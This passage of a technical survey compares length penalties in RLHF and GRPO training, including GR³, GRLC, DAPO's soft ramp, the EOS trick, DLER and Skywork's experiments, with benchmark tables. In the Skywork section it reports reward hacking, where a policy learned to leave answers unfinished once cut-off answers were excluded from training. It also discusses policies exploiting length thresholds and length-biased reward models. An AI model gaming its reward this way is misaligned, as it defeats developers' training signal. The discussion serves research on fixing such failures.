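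This would also make answers grow longer at first and then shorten, as Li, Lou and colleagues observed during chat training. They interpret this as the method improving quality first and then removing padding. From the arithmetic, the turning point appears to depend on the scale of the reward model's scores as much as on quality, so a developer who changes the reward model has to choose α again, as with an additive penalty.

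Weng and colleagues used the same Skywork reward model but took the group's median score as the sigmoid's reference, which keeps typical answers near R = 0.5. They also halved the score differences to avoid the sigmoid's flat top, and they did not divide by the standard deviation. With this setup, the values of α that noticeably shortened answers ranged from 0.1 to 0.6.

### Penalising only answers above a threshold

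A developer could try to get the same protection by penalizing length only when the reward exceeds some threshold τ. Li, Lou and colleagues tried this on chat by adding a penalty of S − 1 to R only if R > τ, where S is their length factor. At every threshold they tried, the learned reward ended up below plain GRPO's, and answers became shorter than the starting model's. Multiplying R by S matched plain GRPO's reward while shortening answers less.

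They blame the jump at the threshold. With α = 0.33 and τ = 0.6, for example, the penalty for an answer of average length is 0.25. An answer with R = 0.59 keeps its full reward, while a slightly better one with R = 0.61 drops to 0.36. Near the threshold, the policy earns more by staying just below it or by making answers very short, and neither improves the answer.

The damage seems to come from penalizing answers that cross a fixed threshold, not from gating in general. Group Relative Length Control (GRLC), which NVIDIA introduced for its Nemotron 3 Nano model, combines an additive length term with a gated bonus. The length term raises or lowers each answer's reward according to where its length falls between the shortest and longest in the group. The shortest answer gets a bonus if its quality is in the group's top fifth. Passing this quality threshold can only raise an answer's reward,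 and the threshold moves with the group. GRLC applies both rules separately to the reasoning and to the final answer. In tests by Weng and colleagues, GRLC performed about as well as GR³.

### Calibrating α

*DRPO*, a paper on efficient reasoning, attributes the loss of accuracy from length penalties under GRPO to negative advantages for correct answers. When a penalty lowers the reward for a long, correct answer below the group's average, training discourages valid reasoning.

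Ideally, every answer with the top reward in its group would keep a positive advantage, but Li, Lou and colleagues show that this is impossible when most of the group is correct. The correct answers' rewards differ only because of length, and the group's average reward is close to theirs, so the longest correct answer must fall below the average. A smaller α does not help, because it shrinks the differences without changing their sign.

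They settle for protecting a typical top answer. They imagine an answer with the group's highest reward, R_max, and the group's mean length, and require that

R_max / (1 + α) ≥ mean of R′ in the group

During a short trial at the start of training, they measure how often groups satisfy this condition for several values of α. They then keep the largest α that satisfies it in nearly all groups, for example 99.9%.

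Suppose four answers to a mathematics problem have lengths of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5 times their mean, and α = 0.33. If one of the average-length answers is wrong, the mean of R′ is 0.57. The correct average-length answer gets 0.752 and the longest gets 0.67, so both have a positive advantage. If all four are correct, the mean rises to 0.758, and the average-length answers fall just below it. An average-length answer always falls below the mean when all rewards are equal and lengths differ, because shortening an answer raises the factor more than lengthening it by the same amount lowers it. Li, Lou and colleagues remove such groups from training.

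*SmartThinker* (2026) instead adjusts the coefficient during training. Its length reward is zero for wrong answers and zero or negative for correct ones. The coefficient is capped at the share of wrong answers in the group divided by the gap between the mean and the lowest length reward. This cap keeps the advantage of every correct answer non-negative. The length penalty falls to zero as the share of wrong answers does.

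Li, Lou and colleagues tested a range of α values on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, using math problems and a correctness check. AIME 2024 is a hard competition exam, and MATH500 has easier problems.

| | AIME 2024 accuracy | Mean tokens | MATH500 accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 16,531 | 83.9 | 5,399 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 13,054 | 85.6 | 7,138 |
| GR³, α = 0.10 | 43.2 | 10,759 | 88.2 | 3,419 |
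| GR³, α = 0.20 | 45.1 | 10,174 | 88.9 | 2,838 |
| GR³, α = 0.33 | 45.2 | 8,381 | 89.3 | 2,214 |
| GR³, α = 0.50 | 40.5 | 7,923 | 87.1 | 1,705 |
| GR³, α = 1.00 | 34.9 | 6,316 | 83.0 | 848 |

The calibrated value, 0.33, did best on both tests. Smaller values left answers longer without improving accuracy, and at 1.00 the model lost most of its gains from training. GR³ beat plain GRPO over much of the range. Li, Lou and colleagues suggest that long, repetitive solutions spread the reward over many tokens that contribute nothing. GR³ also beat plain GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter model, scoring 60.1 on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1 with 11,079 tokens. A baseline that truncates long answers used only 3,272 tokens but scored 49.5.

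### A comparison at matched lengths

On open-ended tasks, the calibration rule did not yield a safe coefficient. Weng and colleagues used GSPO to train Qwen3-4B on 13,000 prompts for instruction-following, writing and decision support. At each penalty strength, they measured how much of the gain in average benchmark score from unpenalised training remained. Their runs also allow a comparison of GR³ with the mostly additive GRLC at similar lengths.

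| GR³ α | Length cut | Gain kept | GRLC strength | Length cut | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.3% | 94.1% | 0.10 | 16.3% | 94.4% |
| 0.2 | 22.9% | 82.8% | 0.15 | 22.6% | 83.5% |
| 0.3 | 32.9% | 75.5% | 0.20 | 31.6% | 74.9% |
| 0.4 | 37.3% | 73.2% | 0.25 | 37.2% | 67.2% |
| 0.6 | 49.1% | 45.4% | 0.30 | 46.9% | 53.5% |

Every α in the table passed the calibration rule in at least 99.9% of groups, including 0.6, which lost more than half of the gain. The rule checks only one hypothetical answer at the top of each group. With graded rewards, that answer can stay well above average while many others move from one side of the average to the other.

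GR³ and GRLC give almost indistinguishable results when they cut length by up to about a third. Another additive variant did worse, keeping 60.0% of the gain while cutting length by 31.2%. It raised the reward of every answer shorter than the group's mean length and lowered the reward of every longer one, regardless of quality. This supports the complaint that an ungated length term rewards brevity in bad answers. But GRLC's results suggest that a bonus reserved for good answers can protect quality about as well as multiplication does.

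These runs were a harder test of GR³ than the earlier chat tests. Without a penalty, training lengthened outputs, including the model's reasoning, only from 3,792 tokens to 4,207. Even the mildest setting, α = 0.1, cut them to 3,477, below the starting length, with a small loss in performance. The heavy losses at higher α are therefore weak evidence of how a factor that only stops answers from growing would perform.

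Weng and colleagues traced part of the loss to answers whose advantage changed sign. Suppose the mean reward in a group is 0.50, and one answer scores 0.52 but is 30% longer than average. With α = 0.3, its reward falls to 0.374, while the group's mean falls to about 0.385. Training then discourages an answer that the reward model scored above average. On stored answers scored by the learned reward model, the length factor reversed the sign of 5.1% of advantages. When they converted the same scores to pass or fail, it reversed only 0.1%. A length factor that seems safe on mathematics with a correctness check can therefore reverse many more advantages when the reward is learned.

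Setting the reversed advantages to zero during training raised the gain kept from 75.5% to 86.8%, with almost no change in length. The paper's own method, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), computes advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus only to answers that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average for such answers. The bonus is larger when those answers have similar scores. QGLAS kept 102.0% of the gain while cutting length by 32.4%. With a fixed bonus it kept only 82.0%, so preserving the sign of each advantage was not enough to keep the full gain.

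GR³ and QGLAS both need several answers per prompt, which standard PPO may not sample. A PPO version of the factor could replace the group's mean length with the length of the reference answer, since the sigmoid already requires one. The per-token penalty would then weaken less as answers grow. If all answers double in length, the percentage of the reward lost to an extra token halves under GR³, because L̄ doubles too. With a fixed reference length equal to the original mean and α = 0.33, it would fall by a fifth.

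## Charging only for overlong answers

Additive and multiplicative penalties lower the reward for every answer, including those that were never too long. Many developers instead set a length limit and act only on answers that exceed it. Some subtract reward for each token past the limit, some give every answer that reaches it the same low score, and some leave such answers out of training.

### A per-token cost past a threshold

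The mildest version is the additive penalty with a free allowance of L₀ tokens:

R′ = R − α·max(0, L − L₀)

Below L₀ the penalty has no effect on the relative odds of two answers, so a reward model that favours length keeps pushing answers up toward the threshold. The invented example used earlier, with a starting mean of 200 tokens and break-even at α = 0.0012, shows how far this can go. Suppose the developer sets L₀ at 300, a length that only about 2% of the starting model's answers exceed. If lengths are normally distributed, the ideal policy's mean lengths are:

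| α | Cost only on tokens past 300 | Cost on every token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.0008 | 332 | 300 |
| 0.0012 | 308 | 200 |
| 0.0016 | 300 | 100 |
| Prohibitive | 289 | As short as possible |

At α = 0.0016, the standard deviation of length also falls from 50 tokens to about 16, because answers pile up around the threshold. The threshold, which almost no answer used to reach, is now the typical length. Any α from break-even upward gives a mean length between 289 and 308 tokens, so α needs far less careful tuning.

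Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, used a curved version of this penalty to train tool-using agents. They used GRPO, with a reward from the task environment, not from a learned model. Each turn can run to 2,000 tokens without a penalty. The penalty then grows to about 0.1 at 5,000 tokens and at most 0.2 beyond that, on a reward that runs from −1 to 1. It applies only to successful runs. Because the penalty is averaged over the turns, adding short turns dilutes it. A 5,000-token turn lowers the reward by 0.1 in a one-turn run, but by only 0.01 if nine short turns surround it.

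### DAPO's soft ramp

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, a GRPO-based system for training reasoning models, added a length term that has since become a common reference point:

- 0, if L ≤ L_max − L_cache
- ((L_max − L_cache) − L) / L_cache, if L is between L_max − L_cache and L_max
- −1, if L > L_max

They set L_max to 20,480 tokens and L_cache to 4,096, so the ramp begins at 16,384. An answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway along the ramp and gets (16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096 = −0.5. Inside the ramp, each extra token lowers the reward by 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, so this is the linear penalty above with a cap on the total penalty.

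The base reward is +1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and −1 if not. The ramp's largest penalty is 1, so a correct answer never scores below 0 and a wrong one never scores above −1. A short wrong answer therefore can't outscore a long correct one. A learned reward has no fixed gap between right and wrong answers, so anyone using the ramp for RLHF has to rescale it.

Yu and colleagues report accuracy on the AIME 2024 exam as they added one technique after another to plain GRPO:

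| Technique added | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Leaving cut-off answers out of the loss | 36 |
| A looser upper limit on probability increases | 38 |
| The soft ramp | 41 |
| Equal weight for every token in the loss | 42 |
| Dropping prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The three-point gain from the ramp is about one problem on a 30-problem exam, and it was measured with the earlier changes already in place. The table doesn't include answer lengths, so it is better evidence that the ramp steadies training than that it shortens answers.

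The change to the loss matters for any penalty that falls only on long answers. Standard GRPO averages the loss within each answer before averaging across answers. A token in a 20,000-token answer therefore gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 2,000-token answer, so a length penalty barely affects the tokens in overlong answers. Averaging over all the tokens in the batch gives every token the same weight.

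### A fixed score for answers that never finish

PPO-based RLHF has had a limit of this kind almost from the start. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 with PPO to write summaries of up to 75 tokens. To make the human judges' task more natural, the researchers showed them only summaries with a line break between tokens 55 and 75, and cut each summary at that break. During PPO, a summary with no line break in that window got a fixed score of −1. The learned reward had been scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs, so −1 was one standard deviation below that model's average.

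Later code checks for the end-of-text token instead, a rule developers call the "EOS trick". *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of OpenAI's later summarisation work, gives two reasons for the rule. It discourages long answers, and it ensures that every score is meaningful. The reward model in that work learned to score an answer only at its end-of-text token, so its score for an answer without one is undefined. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also warns that answers cut off at the limit can get unpredictable scores.

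The fixed score for an answer that runs to the length limit has to be lower than the score a finished answer would get, and −1 is not always low enough. In one example from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the reward model gave −3.4 to a finished summary from the supervised model and −1.7 to the human-written reference, so running to the limit for −1 would have scored higher than either. The PPO model's summary scored 2.9, so a trained policy would score higher by finishing, but a policy early in training or on a hard prompt may not.

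*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, has the same problem. An unfinished run gets −0.5, while a finished run gets a score from a grading rubric, minus 0.6 if its final response contains no reasoning. A finished run without reasoning therefore scores lower than an unfinished one if its rubric score is under 0.1.

A much lower score closes the loophole but can shrink the reward differences among finished answers. The PPO runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gave cut-off answers a large negative reward, such as −10. Suppose 60 of the 64 answers in a batch are finished, and their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scoring the other four at −10 raises the batch's standard deviation to 2.6. If the code divides rewards by that figure, the differences among finished answers shrink to 38% of their former size, and the model learns mostly to finish its answers.

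### Zero reward past the limit

When answers are checked for correctness, the simplest rule is to stop generating at the limit and give an unfinished answer zero, the same as a wrong one. Earlier work had found that this lowers accuracy. In the NVIDIA study *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimisation causes this loss, rather than the penalty. They trained two DeepSeek reasoning models on competition mathematics, with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 16 answers per prompt, and traced the loss of accuracy to three problems.

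The first is in how GRPO normalises advantages. A tight length limit gives zero reward to many sound solutions that run too long. This makes the rewards noisier, and dividing by each group's standard deviation then biases the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead raised AIME accuracy by about three points at nearly the same length.

Clipping also holds back unlikely tokens, because it limits how much one update can raise a token's probability to a fixed proportion of its current value. At the usual setting, a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%. The tokens that hit this cap were often words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning. Raising the cap kept the model using them.

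The last problem is that many prompts provide no useful training signal. At the start of training, all 16 answers scored zero on nearly half the prompts, mostly because they ran past the length limit. Later, all 16 were correct on about 40% of prompts, and training on these easy prompts shortened answers to about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. When Liu and colleagues removed both groups of prompts, answer length fell quickly and then rose again to around the limit.

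| | AIME 2024 accuracy | Mean tokens | MATH accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model before training | 29.8 | 16,916 | 84.3 | 5,500 |
| 1.5B, limit of 4,000 | 34.4 | 3,551 | 87.0 | 1,652 |
| 7B model before training | 55.4 | 13,241 | 93.6 | 3,999 |
| 7B, limit of 4,000 | 55.6 | 3,230 | 94.2 | 1,634 |

They also ran the same recipe with three more elaborate length penalties. These traded accuracy against length at about the same rate as simple truncation, which is good evidence that the form of the penalty mattered less than the rest of the training recipe. Truncation also used less compute, because generation stops at the limit.

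Some accuracy losses have causes other than optimisation. With a stronger 8-billion-parameter model and a limit of 6,000 tokens, AIME accuracy fell from 66.4 to 63.5. Liu and colleagues attribute this to public training data that was too weak for the model, and they recovered the lost accuracy by merging part of the weight changes back into the original model.

Neither DAPO nor DLER used a learned reward, so their results are limited evidence about RLHF. In their setting, an answer that never reaches a result should score zero, but a chat answer cut off at the same point may already contain most of what the user needed.

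### Leaving long answers out of the update

Penalising a cut-off answer can punish reasoning that was going well. Leaving it out of the update avoids that, but it also removes the reason to finish. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a direct comparison, using a variant of GRPO with a correctness check. With an 8,000-token limit, about 40% of answers were cut off in the early steps of a run from the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Training accuracy there is a product:

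accuracy = P(answer finishes) × P(answer is correct, given that it finishes)

Training can raise either factor. When cut-off answers scored zero, the first 100 steps mostly raised the share that finished, while accuracy among finished answers fell sharply. Part of that fall may be a change in the mix, since harder problems began to finish too. The Skywork researchers then tried two ways of leaving cut-off answers out. Both set their advantage to zero, but only one also excluded them from the group's mean and standard deviation. An invented group shows the difference, with one correct answer, one wrong answer and two that hit the limit:

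| | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off answers score zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Left out, but counted in the mean | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Left out entirely | +1 | −1 | 0 |

In the last two rows, a policy that is likely to be wrong does better by never finishing. When the researchers left out cut-off answers entirely, accuracy among finished answers rose as they had hoped, but the share of cut-off answers grew steadily and overall training accuracy fell. They call this a form of reward hacking. All three versions reached the same AIME accuracy when tested with a 32,000-token limit, so the penalty had done no lasting harm, and the researchers kept it in the final recipe.

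This seems to conflict with *DAPO*, where leaving out cut-off answers added six points, but a difference in settings may explain it. DAPO's limit was 20,480 tokens and its starting model had no reasoning training, so fewer answers probably reached the limit early on. Leaving out cut-off answers removes noise when there are only a few, but it removes much of the pressure to be brief when they make up 40% of all answers.

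Singhal and colleagues tested omitting overlong answers in PPO with a learned reward, so their study is the closest evidence for RLHF. They set the threshold 24 tokens above the starting model's mean length, or about 124 tokens on WebGPT, and replaced each longer answer with a random one from the same batch.

| WebGPT | Mean tokens | Mean learned reward | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
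| Starting model | 100 | −0.45 | 42% |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 0.25 | 50% |
| PPO without long answers | 127 | −0.13 | 48% |

The run achieved slightly under half of standard PPO's reward gain with about a fifth of the increase in length. Its win rate was not significantly different from standard PPO's, even though its answers were little more than half as long and the judges may favour length. Its mean answer length ended up just above the threshold. Omitting long answers stops PPO from reinforcing them but does not discourage them.

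On Stack and RLCD, however, the learned reward did not rise. A penalty applied past a length threshold had similar problems, and stricter versions generally made them worse. Singhal and colleagues take these failures as a sign of how much PPO depended on length to raise the reward. They had chosen the 24-token margin to keep training stable, but omitting overlong answers still worked in only one of three settings, which suggests that the method is fragile when the limit is close to the length of ordinary answers.

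### One limit for easy and hard prompts

A length limit that is generous for one prompt can be impossible to meet for another. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model in *DLER* averaged 3,999 tokens on MATH and 13,241 on AIME, so a limit of 4,000 is about its average length on MATH but less than a third of its average on AIME. Padding on an easy question is not penalized as long as the answer stays under the limit, while an answer to a hard question can lose its whole reward because it needs more tokens.

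Liu and colleagues tried to fix this by basing each problem's length limit on how often the model solved it. They trained their finished models for another 150 steps, with a limit of 2,000 tokens on problems the model usually got right and 4,000 on the rest. Average answer length across five benchmarks fell by about 15% for the smaller model and 10% for the larger. Accuracy mostly held, but the larger model's AIME score fell from 55.6 to 53.9.

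Skywork's researchers changed the limit over time instead. They trained at 8,000 tokens until performance levelled off, then raised the limit. The first stage cut mean length from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 while AIME accuracy stayed about the same, and in the later stages both length and accuracy rose. In a separate comparison, a run that started at 8,000 tokens and moved to 16,000 reached the same accuracy as one that used 16,000 throughout, and took about 100 fewer hours over 1,000 steps.

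A learned reward doesn't provide a solve rate for sorting prompts. A developer could instead sample a few answers per prompt from the starting model and set L₀ somewhat above their mean length, much as Singhal and colleagues did for whole datasets. But if the starting model already pads its answers, this limit would allow that padding.

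## What happens as the length coefficient is raised

Any length penalty will shorten answers if the developer raises its coefficient far enough. Going too far can cause three different failures:

- Stalled training: the learned reward never rises above its starting value, so the policy has learned nothing that the reward model values.
- Collapse toward short answers: the policy earns its reward mainly by shortening answers, while their quality stalls or falls.
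- Lost skills: the model gets worse at tasks that the reward does not measure, such as mathematics or programming.

A smaller coefficient should stop a collapse, but it may not help a run that stalled because PPO was badly set up.

### What the reward curves can hide

PPO maximises the penalised reward R′, and a rising curve of R′ can hide a collapse. In the invented example used earlier, the starting model's answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, β is 0.01 and the break-even coefficient is 0.0012. Suppose also that the learned reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.6 with length. The covariance formula for the change in mean length also works for the learned reward:

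change in mean R ≈ Cov(R, R − αL) / β = (Var(R) − α·Cov(R, L)) / β

In the ideal policy, this gives:

| α | Mean length | Rise in learned reward R | Rise in penalised reward R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0008 | 300 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 0.0012 | 200 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.0016 | 100 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The penalised reward rises by 0.68 at both α = 0.0008 and α = 0.0016, although answers grow by half at the lower value and shrink by half at the higher one. At α = 0.0016, 0.16 of the rise comes from answers being 100 tokens shorter.

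Plotting R separately helps, but it is not enough. According to the formula, the learned reward stops rising when

α = Var(R) / Cov(R, L) = b / ρ²

where b is the length slope and ρ is the correlation between reward and length within a prompt. With ρ = 0.72, as for the WebGPT reward model, this happens at 1.9 times break-even. With ρ = 0.13, as for one of the recent reward models, it happens at 59 times break-even. With a recent reward model, then, a penalty can be many times too strong and shorten answers drastically while the learned reward still rises. Spotting a collapse takes the length curve and a separate measure of quality.

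### Stalled training in the first PPO tests

Singhal and colleagues tried the σ version of the penalty on all three of their datasets. On WebGPT and Stack, the learned reward did not rise, and they excluded both runs from their results. On RLCD, training worked:

| RLCD | Mean tokens | Mean learned reward | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59 | 4.4 | 37% |
| Standard PPO | 94 | 5.50 | 50% |
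| PPO with length penalty | 72 | 5.20 | 44% |
| PPO with normalised rewards | 82 | 5.00 | 41% |

The penalised run achieved 73% of standard PPO's reward gain with 37% of its length increase. The simulated annotators preferred standard PPO's answers by more than chance would explain, but those answers were 31% longer and the annotators may favour length. The penalised run's answers were still longer than the starting model's, so their length had not collapsed.

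The last row of the table comes from a run with normalised rewards and no length term. Normalising alone shortened answers, but the length penalty shortened them more and gave a higher learned reward. With 500 prompts, the three-point difference in win rate could be due to chance.

Singhal and colleagues blame PPO's reliance on length for the failure of training on WebGPT and Stack, as they do for the stalled runs that omitted overlong answers. The penalty looks too weak to have removed all incentive to raise the learned reward R. Their α equals σ/N. If σ matches the spread of rewards within a prompt, R stops rising in the ideal policy only when the standard deviation of length exceeds N/ρ. That threshold is 139 tokens on WebGPT, 364 on Stack and 75 on RLCD. They capped training answers at 156 tokens on WebGPT and 256 on Stack, so lengths there could not have varied enough to reach the thresholds.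 Training succeeded only on RLCD, which had the lowest threshold. Differences in reward between prompts lower the true thresholds, but probably not by enough to explain this pattern.

More likely, PPO can learn to write more within a few dozen updates but needs longer to find other ways of raising the score. Once the penalty had removed most of the benefit of length, 150 to 200 updates may have been too few. This explanation agrees with Singhal and colleagues' reading. If it is right, we can't conclude from a stalled run that α was above break-even. Longer training may not help, though, because Singhal and colleagues tried runs of up to 400 updates and generally saw no improvement.

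### A sweep judged at equal lengths

A penalty that trains well is still a poor choice if another method gives better answers of the same length. *ODIN* (Chen et al.) compared methods by their frontier, the best score any run achieved at each mean length.

In one experiment, Vicuna-7B was trained with PPO for 702 updates on 7,494 prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by people. The ordinary reward model, trained on 22,065 examples from the same collection, had a strong length bias. It ranked 86.8% of pairs correctly when the preferred answer was the longer one, but only 39.3% when it was the shorter one.

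GPT-4 then compared each trained model with the original Vicuna on 300 prompts, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. The results give a win score:

win score = 50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / prompts

A model that wins as often as it loses scores 50, and one with 150 wins and 90 losses scores 70.

With α between 0.00005 and 0.001, the length penalty raised the frontier above that of the same reward model without a penalty. Retraining the reward model to ignore length raised the frontier further. The retrained model has two outputs whose sum predicts human preferences. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and PPO then uses only the second. On held-out comparisons, this second output was almost as accurate as the ordinary reward model (69.2% against 70.1%), and its rank correlation with length was 0.01, compared with 0.42 for the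 ordinary model. Chen and colleagues point out that a constant penalty per token can remove only a linear relationship between reward and length.

A frontier includes only the best results, so a method with more runs has more chances to look good. Chen and colleagues ran fewer experiments with the length penalty than without it, but for the direct comparison they kept only runs whose other settings matched. They had tried several values of α at each of those settings, so the penalty had more data points than the other methods. This strengthens the finding that the penalty did worse than the retrained reward model and weakens the finding that it did better than no penalty.

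The frontier also leaves out the runs that went badly, so it shows what a developer can achieve after searching over α, β, the learning rate and the clipping limits. Someone who picks one value of α and trains once will probably get a worse result.

Chen and colleagues also ran a small human study. Eight college students compared answers from the best penalised models with answers from the best models trained on the retrained reward model. They did this at three mean lengths, about 220, 238 and 265 tokens, with 60 prompts per length and at least three ratings per sample. The students preferred the retrained reward model's policies at all three lengths, by a margin that grew with length. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary win rate because the mean lengths were matched. For the same reason, although the raters' instructions listed brevity as a criterion, that should not have favoured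 either side much.

In one example from the paper, the penalised model was asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9. It correctly replied that the sum is 8, then added a reminder that this is basic mathematics, said it was glad to help and invited more questions, using 69 tokens in total. With the retrained reward model, the policy made the same correction in 18 tokens. Chen and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, but it fits the earlier point that a length penalty corrects no other fault in the reward model. If the reward model gives higher scores to responses with a friendly sign-off, the policy may cut other text first.

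### Skills outside the reward

A judge of chat answers may not notice that a model has become worse at mathematics. Li and colleagues tested this with a penalty of 0.001 × length in PPO runs on 20,000 general prompts. They measured accuracy on nine benchmarks, none of which supplied the training reward. One starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on human preferences:

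| Benchmark | Baseline | PPO, no penalty | PPO, 0.001 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.93 | 84.61 | 75.97 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 77.21 | 76.42 | 73.15 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.83 | 70.06 | 65.47 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 72.31 | 72.33 | 65.13 |
| ProcessBench (finding errors in solutions) | 25.39 | 29.49 | 24.91 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 66.50 | 53.89 | 78.90 |
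| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 64.52 | 65.69 | 61.10 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 70.12 | 68.29 | 60.37 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 32.64 | 49.01 | 47.20 |
| Average | 62.83 | 63.31 | 61.36 |

The baseline is apparently the starting model before PPO. With the penalty, seven of the nine scores fell, by 5.7 points on average. Large gains on RACE and TriviaQA offset most of this drop, so the overall average fell by only 1.47 points.

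The penalty probably contributed little to the gain on TriviaQA, since PPO without it produced a slightly larger gain. The RACE score, however, fell in all five of the paper's other PPO runs from this model and rose only with the penalty, by 12 points. RACE questions are multiple choice, so a model that just states its choice may do better than one that explains at length, particularly if the scoring program has trouble finding the answer in a long reply. Answers to mathematics and programming problems need working or code, which a length penalty discourages.

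When training started from a weaker model, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, PPO with the penalty raised the average from 55.68 to 56.54. PPO without a penalty reached 56.94, so the penalty lowered the average by only 0.40 points. GSM8K rose from 74.83 to 77.18. On HellaSwag and MMLU, the penalised model's scores matched the baseline's to two decimal places, which suggests that training may not have changed this model much.

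The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are the clearest sign that a length penalty in PPO can make a model lose skills, but they come from a single coefficient. The paper's text reports neither the penalised model's answer length nor its win rate on chat prompts, so it is impossible to tell whether answers had collapsed generally or whether a moderate cut in length was enough to hurt mathematics and code. A sweep from zero upward would have shown whether a smaller penalty avoids the damage. Li and colleagues' remedy, a reward model trained to ignore length, raised the averages to 66.20 and 59.25.

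### Where the 0.001 comes from

Li and colleagues credit their penalty to *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a guide to training with repeated rounds of preference data. There, the penalty was used in choosing training pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), not in PPO. In each round, the policy generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a training pair. When the trained model's answers turned out much longer than the starting model's, Dong and colleagues tested subtracting a length penalty from the scores used for ranking.

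When answers are ranked to choose pairs for DPO, a length penalty matters only if it changes which answer comes first or last. DPO learns from the order of the pair and ignores the size of the gap between the scores. In PPO, each token's penalty feeds into the advantages at every update, and its effect depends on β and on how the code normalises rewards. A coefficient that works for ranking may therefore be far too strong or too weak in PPO.

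The penalty's size also depends on the unit of length. Li and colleagues' formula multiplies 0.001 by "len(y)", which most readers will take to mean tokens. If a program counted characters instead, the penalty per token would be about four times as large in English.

The reward model matters too. Dong and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.06 between reward and length among answers to the same prompt, compared with 0.19 for an older reward model. Their policy's answers still grew substantially, so even a weak length bias can build up when each round of training starts from the previous one.

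### A weak penalty and a curved bias

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, also tested a length penalty outside PPO, which they avoided because of its cost and its sensitivity to settings. In one test, the reward model picked the best of eight answers. In the other, it relabelled 8,000 preference pairs for DPO. The win rates below are length-controlled, with the supervised model as the opponent:

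| | Win rate, no penalty | Win rate, penalty | Tokens, no penalty | Tokens, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, best of eight | 68.25 | 69.22 | 148 | 144 |
| Gemma2-9B, best of eight | 62.91 | 62.69 | 179 | 158 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 58.56 | 57.67 | 254 | 227 |
| Gemma2-9B, DPO | 57.35 | 57.78 | 267 | 250 |

The length penalty that Zhao and colleagues tested shortened answers by 3% to 12% and changed the win rate by less than a point in either direction. They do not give the coefficient, but it was probably small. On pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, the Qwen reward model's accuracy rose only from 56.9% to 59.0%. Their own method, which retrains the reward model, shortened answers more and had higher win rates in all four tests, though a stronger penalty might have closed part of the gap.

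Their result on the shape of the bias is more useful for choosing α. They fitted a flexible curve to reward against length, and it rose in a nearly straight line up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that, it was much flatter and in some cases sloped slightly downward.

Answer length could collapse suddenly if the learned reward rises with length and then levels off. Suppose each extra token adds 0.002 to the learned reward up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. Ignoring the KL penalty, any length coefficient α below 0.002 brings long answers back toward 100 tokens, so a developer who tries 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0015 will see similar results. Just above 0.002, the penalty on each token exceeds the reward its length adds, and only the reward for the answers' content keeps them from shrinking further.

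The fitted curve pools answers to different prompts, so it may not match the slope within a prompt. The curve's bend made little difference to Zhao and colleagues' method. When they replaced the curve with a straight line, the best-of-eight win rate fell only from 72.59 to 71.67.

### Collapse in sweeps with verified answers

None of these PPO runs clearly shows a collapse toward short answers. Training on problems with verifiable answers offers better evidence, because accuracy measures quality directly. In GR³'s sweep over α, described earlier, accuracy was best at a middle value, and the strongest setting finished training with lower accuracy than the starting model on the easier mathematics test.

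Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, checked how general this pattern is. They trained three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, using DAPO's version of GRPO, a correctness check and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. They left out DAPO's soft ramp so that it would not interfere with the penalties under test. On the smallest model, they swept the strength of three length-control methods:

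- RLOO-LP lowers the reward of correct answers according to how their length compares with other correct answers to the same prompt.
- ALP charges for every token, at a higher rate on prompts that the model usually solves.
- DRPO gives shorter correct answers more weight in training and leaves the reward alone.

As penalties became stronger and answers shorter, accuracy often held steady or rose at first and then fell. On the AIME 2024 exam, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 19.5% with more than 12,000 tokens per answer without a penalty, and 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens under the best ALP setting. Programming tests on the smallest model followed the same pattern. For Qwen3-1.7B, however, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised run. The best penalty strength also varied between methods and models, so a published coefficient is only a rough starting point, even when the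 reward is the same correctness check.

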